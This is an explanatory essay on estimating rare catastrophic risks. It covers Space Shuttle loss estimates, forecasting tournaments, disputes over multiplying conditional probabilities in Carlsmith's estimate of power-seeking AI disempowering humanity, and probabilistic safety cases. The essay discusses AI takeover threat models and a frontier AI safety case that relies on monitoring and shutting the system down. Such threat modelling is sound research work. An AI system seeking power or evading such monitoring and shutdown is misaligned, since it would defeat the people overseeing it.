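Estimates made before the first loss differed by a factor of almost 3,000. According to collectSPACE, a space news site, managers put the risk at 1 in 100,000 per flight and engineers at about 1 in 100. A NASA director quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* gave the agency's earlier figure as 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues list two estimates by outside analysts. The last two columns show what each figure would imply if it had applied to all 135 flights:

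| Source of the estimate | Risk per flight | Expected losses | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| NASA, as a director later recalled | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982 (highest figure) | 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 1 in 120 |
| Engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| R. K. Weatherwax, 1983 | 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

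Two losses are enough to reject the managers' figure, but too few to tell whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 35 was closer to the true risk. Wiggins relied on engineering judgement, while Weatherwax made more use of failure data.

The flight record before *Challenger* could not have settled the argument. After 24 flights without a loss, the rule of three gave an upper limit of about one loss in eight flights, which did not rule out any figure in the table. The successful flights still made people more confident. Benjamin and colleagues cite two scholars who argued that those 24 flights encouraged NASA to keep "fine-tuning" the Shuttle until it broke.

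NASA later used its most complete risk model, which included lessons from both accidents, to estimate how dangerous the early flights had been. According to collectSPACE, the risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. collectSPACE presents these figures as the real odds, but they are also estimates. They imply an average of 2.6 losses in 25 flights, and there was one. If they were right, the chance of no more than one loss was about 25%, so they are plausible but may be too high.

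Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. It then fell in steps, mostly after accidents had exposed those causes. But when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank, to comply with a safety directive, more debris struck the Shuttle and the risk, as estimated in hindsight, rose by about 80%. An unpublished analysis from about the same time, in 1998, put the risk at 1 in 234, down from 1 in 131 three years earlier.

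Engineers knew of both dangers before the accidents. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets had a long history of erosion. Foam from the fuel tank was also known to damage the Shuttle. People underestimated how likely these faults were to destroy it. In each accident, a fault in one part damaged another. Hot gas from a booster reached the fuel tank, and foam from the tank broke the edge of a wing. Tests of separate parts tend not to reveal such interactions.

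To estimate the effect of this mistake, Benjamin and colleagues revised the hindsight model to exclude knowledge gained from the accidents. They concluded that a detailed risk model built just before the 25th flight would have produced an estimate of about a fifth of the actual risk. This comparison assumes that the hindsight figures are correct. If they are too high, the gap was smaller.

### Why new systems fail more often than predicted

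The Shuttle and the reactors are known for their accidents, so their risk models are not a fair sample. Rocket launches provide a larger record. For the systems that Benjamin and colleagues examined, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with about 7% of all launches. Cross and Vesely (2018) report in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets fail much more often in early flights than risk models predict. Such models typically describe a mature rocket, after testing and flights have exposed many of its faults.

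The size of the gap seems to depend on how new the design is. Benjamin and colleagues compared the initial failure rates of three rocket families with the rates they attributed to known risks. The initial rate was about 10 times the known-risk rate for the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about 3 times for the American Atlas. The two rates were about equal for Delta, whose designers had replaced the unreliable parts of an earlier rocket. Most of these programmes had no risk model at the time, so the ratios depend on how the researchers interpreted the failure record. They warn that other methods give quite different initial failure rates.

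For both the rockets and the Shuttle, they found that the risk typically halved after about 40 flights, because engineers fixed each unexpected fault after it appeared. They recommend that NASA leave a margin between the calculated risk of a new system and the highest risk it will accept. Past ratios of 3 to 10 suggest how large that margin might need to be for a rocket. Those ratios are a poor guide for a technology whose first serious failure could be permanent, since nobody would be able to fix the fault and try again.

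### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Estimates of human extinction have no comparable record, so researchers have looked for evidence in people's forecasts of nearer events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that helped others forecast better.

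*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The paper reports large disagreements and "minimal convergence" after months of argument.

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, scoring at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

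Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI. On average, experts had assigned a probability of 24.6% to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, and superforecasters had assigned 9.7%. The largest surprise was AI performance at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, to which experts had assigned 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median expert expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

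The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the more accurate forecasters had tended to give higher or lower estimates of extinction, that might have been a reason to favour their view.

This was a weak test of the skill that matters for catastrophes. Individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change, or of extending current trends. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who always predicts no change will score well on such questions until the year of the catastrophe, much as the Shuttle's managers seemed to be right for 24 flights.

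### How far estimates of extinction can spread

Individual estimates differ even more than the medians do. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, describes a survey in which AI experts estimated the chance of human extinction within five years. Their answers ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, a ten-billion-fold range. The arithmetic mean of those extremes is about 5%, and the geometric mean of their odds is about one in a million. When answers are this far apart, the method used to combine them can affect the combined estimate more than most respondents' answers do.

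Wording can matter almost as much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and the median answer was 5%. In a follow-up survey of the same group, it first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to numbers people have just seen. At least one of the medians must be wrong by a very large factor.

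Trying to be modest can also produce large errors. In titotal's example, a man who knows little about volcanoes thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so 5% is about 700 times too high.

Data on smaller disasters give limited help in estimating the risk of much larger ones. Researchers compiled a list of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths and how often attacks of that size occur. Extending that relationship to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data span only about three orders of magnitude in deaths, and the estimate extends them by another seven. According to titotal, a very slight downward curve in the relationship would make the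 result at least 1,000 times smaller.

titotal concludes that such estimates are too uncertain to be informative. The Shuttle suggests a limit to that conclusion. The engineers' rough figure of 1 in 100 was a far better guide than the managers' 1 in 100,000, and NASA would have done well to take the difference seriously. But engineers could learn from the behaviour of actual boosters, while nobody has watched a species like ours come close to extinction from the causes in these surveys.

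### What a short-run record can support

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to producing useful estimates of existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and good stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Even waiting until 2100 would do little to show whose forecasts were better. Nobody would be left to compare them if humanity had died out, and survival would favour the superforecasters over the experts by only 1.05 to 1, because the median superforecaster gave it a probability of 99% and the median expert 94%.

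Near-term events can test particular steps in an argument. The four AI results favour the experts' view of how fast AI would improve, but they are not independent, because all four depend on the same general progress in AI. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the experts' view by between about 2 and 4 to 1. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would give about 65 to 1.

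Even decisive evidence about the speed of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement about extinction unresolved. Suppose a superforecaster gives AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, based on a 50% chance that sufficiently powerful AI arrives by then and a 0.76% chance that it causes extinction if it does. If she becomes certain that such AI will arrive, her estimate doubles to 0.76%, still about a quarter of the experts' 3%. The rest of the gap comes from the second probability, and test scores and mathematics competitions provide very little evidence about it.

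A forecaster's general record can still show whether she keeps up with events and avoids extreme overconfidence. Checking whether her very small probabilities are the right size takes much more evidence. If she gives a 1% chance to each of 100 independent events and none happens, their average probability could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. So that record could not show whether her 1% for extinction should have been 3%, even if extinction were the same kind of question.

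The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by less than 1.1 to 1.

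## Step-by-step estimates of existential risk and the dispute over them

Some writers split an extinction catastrophe into stages, estimate the probability of each stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the results. They do this because a single figure for the chance of extinction doesn't show where two people disagree. Critics say this method can make almost any event look unlikely. Defenders reply that the multiplication is valid, and that people who estimate the total directly face the same difficulties without noticing them.

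### Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the most widely discussed estimate of this kind, and the health economist borrowed its six steps for a survey. Carlsmith considered whether humanity would permanently lose power by 2070 to AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Such a system might seek power whatever its goal, because power helps with most goals. In this section, a misaligned system is one that would seek power in ways nobody intended, in the situations it actually meets.

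Carlsmith gave each of his six premises a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, asked others to review the report, and twelve of them gave their own figures. In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment collected figures from a group of superforecasters. The table leaves out two of the twelve reviewers, one who merged several premises and another who may have misread a premise.

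| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Product so far | Ten reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 10% to 90% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
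| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| That loss drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

Carlsmith expects early failures to serve as warnings and companies to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He still gives the fourth premise 65%, because the estimate is conditional on the second and third premises, and anyone who accepts those is already imagining systems that are misaligned and tempting to use. Without those assumptions, his figure would be much lower.

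The six figures multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that don't fit every premise. In May 2022 he raised his total to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual estimates could have produced this large increase. For example, raising the probabilities of the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%.

He also tried low and high values for every premise and got totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. (*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* recommends using probability distributions for such estimates instead of single figures.)

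The twelve reviewers' totals ran from 1 in 5 million to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. Splitting the estimate into premises shows where they differ. The lowest total came from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%. Those two figures alone lower his total by a factor of 32,000 relative to Carlsmith's. Thorstad still disputes the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He contends that it needs a strong version of the claim that agents with very different goals would all seek power, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. Readers can judge that objection whatever they think of multiplying probabilities.

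Nate Soares gave the highest total, 77%, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number was much too low. He multiplied the probabilities of only three steps: 85% that the systems would be feasible by 2070, 95% that alignment would be difficult, and 95% that catastrophe would follow if both were true.

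Some overall estimates did not match the product of the estimates for each step. One reviewer's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. The superforecasters' combined figures multiply to 0.2%, but their combined estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1%. Combining a group's answers to each question before multiplying can produce such a gap even if every member is consistent. A single reviewer's gap is harder to explain that way. He may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind or not trusted the result of multiplying.

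### Nate Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky calls the mistake he sees in such estimates the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, when Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each stage, which puts his overall chance at no more than about 1.6% (0.5⁶), but Trump won the nomination.

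Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, which sets out Yudkowsky's view, attributes the error mainly to a failure to condition on the earlier stages. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the six stages in Silver's forecast. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, put Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%. Silver knew that he needed conditional probabilities, but people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when one happens. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates the following spring, rather than a Trump who had already survived four stages.

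A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate has a 10% chance of having strong support, in which case he passes each of six stages 90% of the time. Otherwise he passes each stage 40% of the time. An analyst who judges each stage separately gives him a 45% chance of passing it, and so a 0.8% chance of passing all six. The correct figure is 5.7%, because every stage he passes is evidence that his support is strong. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 64%, but the analyst would still put it at 20%.

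A common factor of this kind may have influenced Carlsmith's reviewers. The four who gave the third premise a probability of at least 70% gave the fifth between 64% and 95%. Of the six who gave the third premise a lower probability, only one put the fifth above 50%. For instance, someone who expects AI abilities to jump suddenly will think that alignment is harder and that people would have less time to recover from a failure. An analyst who is unsure about sudden jumps should therefore raise her estimate for the fifth premise when she assumes the third is true.

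Another mistake is reluctance to give high probabilities. The market's 75% corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention. Anyone who had proposed those figures without a market to cite might have sounded overconfident. People who have read about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid such high figures. A determined sceptic can also always lower the overall estimate by adding another uncertain stage.

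The last mistake is to treat an optional stage as necessary. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the fight Silver expected in the sixth never took place. Yudkowsky didn't think this had much effect on Silver's forecast, but he had often seen the mistake elsewhere.

### What Trump's victory can show

Trump's nomination does not prove that 2% was a bad forecast. Someone who gives a 2% chance to each of 50 unrelated events should expect one of them to happen. If another forecaster had said 10%, the result would favour that forecast by 5 to 1, which isn't enough to settle which was better. Arbital accepts that a low forecast may have been reasonable in advance and instead criticises the implied 25% for the last two stages.

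Even the 25% is hard to test, because it was an average over every way Trump might have passed the first four stages, including narrow escapes. By March, the bettors knew how he had actually passed them. A good forecaster could have said 25% in August and 75% in March. Correcting the last two stages would not have changed the original forecast much. The total is 4.5% with 50% for each of the first four stages, 80% for the fifth and 90% for the sixth. It reaches 12% if the chances rise gradually, for example 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 80% and 90%.

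Silver's own admission is better evidence of a mistake. Grindley's *Not Even Nate Silver Got Donald Trump Right* quotes him as writing in 2016, "We didn't just get unlucky: We made a big mistake", and adds that he had not based his early dismissal of Trump on the numbers. Silver still put Trump's chances well below 20% about six months before Trump secured the nomination, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*. A rival forecaster argues in the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* that it became possible to recognise Trump as a serious contender sometime between July 2015 and January 2016. On that account, Silver's worst error was revising his forecast too slowly as the evidence came in. This fits Yudkowsky's diagnosis, since someone who learns slowly from stages that have happened will probably learn even less from stages he only imagines.

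### A five-stage estimate and a reply

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and estimated the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%. He listed five things that might prevent disaster and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had failed:

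| What might prevent disaster | Chance that it does | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers find another way to make them safe | 70% | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 40% |
| They are unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

The probabilities in the last column multiply to 2.6%. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the estimate contains all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky identified.

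Bentham's Bulldog had already denied this. He pointed out that he had conditioned on the earlier failures, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply at all. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a Trump who had passed three stages would very likely pass the rest, whereas disaster was not close to guaranteed even if people built misaligned agents and had no warning.

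Harms answers that calling a figure conditional doesn't make it conditional. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism in the third row include steering a system's drives by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the behaviour that developers want. But the third row assumes that this kind of training has already failed. Harms suggests merging the second and third rows. Combined, they give researchers a 91% chance of making the systems safe in time, which readers may find easier to judge than two separate figures of 70%.

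Small corrections for this double counting would change the total considerably. If the failure of ordinary training lowered the chance of finding another method from 70% to 40%, the total would be 5.2%. If it also lowered the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 30%, the total would be 9.1%.

Harms also lists routes to disaster that the five rows leave out. People might use an obedient AI to build a biological weapon, one rogue system might overpower many safe ones, or AI might gradually outcompete people without any attack. The disagreement over the first route is partly about which question to answer. Bentham's Bulldog had separately estimated a risk of about 8% that people would use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, while Harms thinks a reader who asks whether superintelligence leads to disaster wants one figure that covers both this risk and the one estimated in the five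 rows.

The charge of choosing middling figures rests on a remark by Bentham's Bulldog that someone who takes an outside view of each step, judging it by how similar cases usually turn out, will find considerable uncertainty about many of them. Harms objects that a narrow hypothetical stage deep inside an argument has no similar cases. Suppose someone gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given survival so far, because 99% feels reasonable for any single year. Together, these estimates imply a 63% chance of disaster within the century.

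### The same bias in the other direction

In that example, reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes disaster look more likely. The direction of the effect depends on how the analyst divides the argument, as it did with the errors in the experiments.

Suppose a disaster requires ten steps, each with a true conditional probability of 98%. The disaster's true probability is 82%, but an analyst who is unwilling to go above 90% for any step gets 35%. Now suppose a disaster could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a true probability of 2%. The disaster's true probability is 18%, but an analyst who is unwilling to go below 10% for any route gets 65%.

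Both cases use the same calculation, because people survive the second disaster only if they avoid all ten routes. The analyst has again used 0.9 where the true figure is 0.98. Her reluctance makes any outcome that requires all ten things to happen look too unlikely.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts Carlsmith's approach, in which all six conditions must be true for a catastrophe, with one that Soares described in 2022, in which any of several conditions could cause a catastrophe. Soares thinks many things must go right for humanity to survive. Another of Carlsmith's reviewers made a related complaint, that the report focused on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when it should have focused on how humanity could reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely. He thought this framing lowered everyone's estimates.

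An online dialogue between two fictional characters applies the charge of a multiple-stage fallacy to pessimists. The pessimist argues that two dozen things will change between when AI is weak enough to correct and when it is too strong, and that engineers will not get all of them right on the first attempt, so disaster is nearly certain. The optimist asks how this differs from the fallacy. If the true chance of success were 0.9, someone who split it into 24 steps and gave each 0.95 would get 0.29. Getting 0.9 would require giving each step about 0.996, which sounds absurdly confident.

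The optimist compares this with a program that generates pictures. The same training improved its hands, birds, colours and composition together, so these were never separate obstacles, though a pessimist could have argued beforehand that nobody could get all of them right. The pessimist therefore needs a reason to think that the problems of controlling advanced AI won't also be solved together, although the example doesn't show that they will be. In the dialogue, he dismisses the question without giving one.

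Real risks often combine the two structures. One forum writer estimated the risk from the first AGI project by multiplying 35%, 25%, 75% and 80%, which gives 5.25%. He put the risk from all projects over time at about 25%, because humanity would have to survive every one. If each project carried the same risk independently, five projects would give a total risk of 24%, and ten would give 42%. If all the projects would succeed or fail together, the total would stay at 5.25% however many there were. His estimate therefore depends more on the number of projects and how much they have in common than on modest changes to the four figures he multiplied.

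### The case for splitting an estimate

Multiplying correct conditional probabilities cannot give a wrong answer, because the chain rule is a theorem. A commenter on the dialogue joked that some readers had fallen for a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" by remembering the fallacy's name but forgetting the mistakes it refers to. Those mistakes are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly on earlier stages.

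The same commenter gave an example of how to condition well. Suppose a team of AI developers notices each of three problems only after it occurs, then fixes it. An analyst should become less confident that the team will prevent the fourth problem, whereas she should become more confident if the team had prevented the first three. How the team got through the three problems is much more informative than the fact that it did, so she should specify which history her estimate for the fourth stage assumes.

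Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was a blog post in which Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his figures were conditional. His probability that the cryonics company would go out of business, for example, assumed that society had not collapsed. He gave a low probability to revival being too expensive, because people who had reached that stage would probably have very cheap computers.

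He had considered other routes, but thought that reviving the frozen body directly had less than a 0.1% chance of success. He admitted one error of the kind Yudkowsky described, which he had since corrected. An early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure. He also denied looking for reasons to be sceptical. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before building the model he had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up.

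Kaufman thinks the method is generally useful. Businesses use it to predict how many website visitors will become customers, by estimating what share will complete each step, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the total. But a business can measure those shares, so the comparison supports splitting a catastrophe into steps only where someone has data on them. A forecaster who discussed Carlsmith's report online gave a closer comparison. He said good forecasters often split political questions into stages, because people tend to overestimate how readily a minor clash leads to a war. His own longest chain had about four steps.

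Neither side has much evidence about how often the method fails. Yudkowsky offered two examples, and nobody yet knows whether cryonics will work. Kaufman asked readers for more examples of success or failure. The experiments on decomposition found that splitting a question improves estimates of some quantities and worsens estimates of others, so banning the method in general seems no better supported than trusting it in general.

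Carlsmith had anticipated most of the criticism. He warned that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when they estimate later ones, that adding premises tends to lower the total, and that catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For that last reason, he described his estimates as lower bounds. But he pointed out that people who use few premises or forecast the conclusion directly may overlook how many things have to happen. The biases in multi-premise estimates therefore don't show that these alternatives are better.

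Carlsmith's defence is strongest against people who would replace the six premises with an overall impression, because in the experiments people overestimated the chance that several events would all happen when they judged it as a whole. It is weaker against Soares, who also multiplied conditional probabilities but used very different figures for the steps and got 77%. Choosing a method can't settle whose figures are right.

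### One long argument or many

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell and later of Open Philanthropy, proposed in 2014 that people should rely less on any single chain of reasoning. He contrasted two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model, makes her best guess about each part and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, she considers the decision from several points of view and weighs the conclusion she reaches from each by how much she trusts that view. A very uncertain argument therefore has limited influence, however extreme its conclusion.

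Suppose a city is deciding whether to license a laboratory. A ten-step calculation puts the annual risk of an outbreak at 1 in 10 million, the record of similar laboratories suggests 1 in 1,000, and experienced inspectors say 1 in 10,000. An official who relies only on the calculation will be wrong by a factor of 100 if one step is. An official who gives half the weight to the calculation and a quarter to each of the others gets an average of about 1 in 3,600, and a hundredfold error in the calculation would raise that average by only 2%. (Karnofsky weighs recommendations, not numbers, but an average shows the effect.)

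This stability has drawbacks for the second official. Even a perfect calculation cannot bring her estimate below about 1 in 3,600 unless she changes the weights. She also has to choose those weights, usually with less explicit reasoning than went into the calculation. Karnofsky recognised the trade-off, and thought sequence thinking was better for laying out reasons so that others could criticise them and cluster thinking for reaching the final decision.

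Using many arguments helps only if they are not all versions of the same one. Carlsmith noted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, most of whom were in those positions because they worried about it. Averaging his estimate with theirs would have given most of the weight to one point of view while appearing to include several. He also worried that his scenario was "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong. That worry comes from outside his six premises, and he tried to allow for it when choosing his figures. In cluster thinking, it would instead be a separate argument with its own weight.

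### Checks that both sides could accept

Some ways of catching these mistakes don't depend on who is right about AI. Before estimating anything, an analyst can set her list of stages and the total that would change her decision, as Kaufman did with his threshold. This makes it harder to keep adding stages until the answer looks right.

She can also split a stage she rated at 0.9 into three smaller steps. Their probabilities must multiply to 0.9, so they should average about 0.965. If she gives each step 0.9 instead, their product is 0.73, and she has found the bias in her figures.

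Dividing the whole argument into different premises tests more of it. Carlsmith wrote a version with three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He also restated the argument in terms of avoiding catastrophe and again got about 5%. He thought this did little to remove the bias, because he was already used to the six premises and had tried to keep all the versions consistent. Giving each version to different people who had not seen the others would be a stronger test. Pessimists could test their lists of things that must go right in the same way.

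Adding a line for everything the list leaves out would also help. The reviewer whose estimates for the six premises implied 44% gave a total of 65%, so 21 percentage points came from something other than those estimates. Listing this difference separately would let other people ask what it contains.

The most useful check compares conditional forecasts with what people believe once the conditions are met. In August 2015, Silver's list implied that Trump would have a 25% chance of winning the nomination after passing four stages. If Silver had written that number down and asked whether he would believe it in March, he might have revised his probabilities for the later stages before anyone voted. Carlsmith's original figures similarly imply that the risk is about 10% if the first two premises are true. He can ask now whether he would give a higher figure in that case. If he would, his probabilities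 for the later premises are too low.

This requires people to agree on when a premise has come true. Carlsmith acknowledged that his premises were not precise enough for a prediction market, and two later commentators argued about the second, which concerns incentives to build such systems. One thought it obvious that strong incentives already existed, and offered to bet on it with spending of more than $1 billion a year as the test. The other had a much larger sum in mind, and put the probability at 90% to 95% because a different kind of system might prove more competitive by the time anyone could build these.

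## Safety cases that put a number on each step

In Britain, a company that runs an offshore oil platform or a railway has to write a safety case, which explains why it believes the operation is safe. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace this practice to a British committee of the 1970s, which found that fixed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. A safety case can have many more steps than Carlsmith's six premises, and some engineers give each step a probability.

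### Claims, evidence and side-claims

A safety case is structured as a tree. The claim at the top is about the whole system, for example that it is safe to use in a given setting. Narrower claims support that one, and evidence such as test reports is at the bottom.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) sets out a strict version of the method. In one example, engineers test software on random inputs, and a separate program checks whether each output is correct. The claim that the testing was sound rests on three narrower claims: the checker is reliable, the procedure was sound, and the tested software is the software people will use. These are enough only if nothing else could have spoiled the tests. Bloomfield and Rushby want the author of a safety case to state that condition as a side-claim and support it with its own evidence.

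Once the side-claim is included, the parent claim must be true if everything below it is true, so the inference itself adds no doubt. An author who can't yet close a gap can insert a placeholder side-claim meaning "something missing here". Because the placeholder has no supporting evidence, readers can see that the step is incomplete.

Evidence never guarantees a claim, so it needs a different check. Suppose the engineers had tested the checker only on an earlier version of the software. It could have done well there whether or not it can handle requirements that have changed since, so its good results are no evidence that it can handle them.

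Reviewers also search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference between them. The author has to answer each defeater, change the system, or openly accept the remaining risk.

An assessor assigns probabilities only after that. She gives one to each of the lowest claims, based on its evidence, and one to each side-claim, then works upwards. If she thinks the parts are independent, she multiplies their probabilities. Otherwise, she can use the sum-of-doubts rule to find a guaranteed minimum for the probability that they all hold.

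### A trial on a case about cyberattacks

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this on part of a safety case for an advanced AI system. The full case argues that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. Nobody can test in advance for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so this part claims instead that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline.

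Three narrower claims support this, each with its own evidence and side-claim. Barrett and colleagues made up the probabilities for illustration:

| Claim | Probability given the evidence | Probability of the side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff update the safety case within five days of detection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
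| The developer takes the system offline within one more day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The evidence for the last claim is a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and the side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. A seventh part is the side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay, which has a probability of 0.8. Multiplying all seven probabilities gives 0.17, which Barrett and colleagues round to 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives no lower bound above zero.

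They then worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the seven-day claim. An assessor who is equally sure of all seven parts needs about 99.3% confidence in each. The two methods barely differ here, because dividing 0.05 by seven allows a doubt of 0.0071 per part, and taking the seventh root of 0.95 allows 0.0073. A case with 100 such parts would need about 99.95% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify even 99.3% for claims about how people will behave.

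They write that the sum-of-doubts rule is exact when the parts fail independently, but it is exact only when no two parts can fail together. Two independent parts with a doubt of 0.1 each have a combined doubt of 0.19, not 0.2, because both fail 1% of the time. They also say, incorrectly, that the guaranteed minimum assumes independence. Neither mistake changes their results.

As with the engineer's case for the dam, 0.17 is the chance that the whole argument holds, not the chance that the developer would meet the deadline. The developer could still meet it if monitoring took two days and staff updated the safety case in three days. The figure also depends on the assumption that the parts are independent, but Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may support all three activities, in which case they would tend to succeed or fail together.

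### Asking language models for the probabilities

To estimate the probabilities at the bottom of the tree, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. They replaced the experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told them to play roles such as economist or policy analyst. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards the copies whose answers had changed least.

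Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All were posted after the model's training data ended and had known answers by the time of the trial. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than Metaculus's human forecasters and was better calibrated, although the humans sometimes had over six months' more information.

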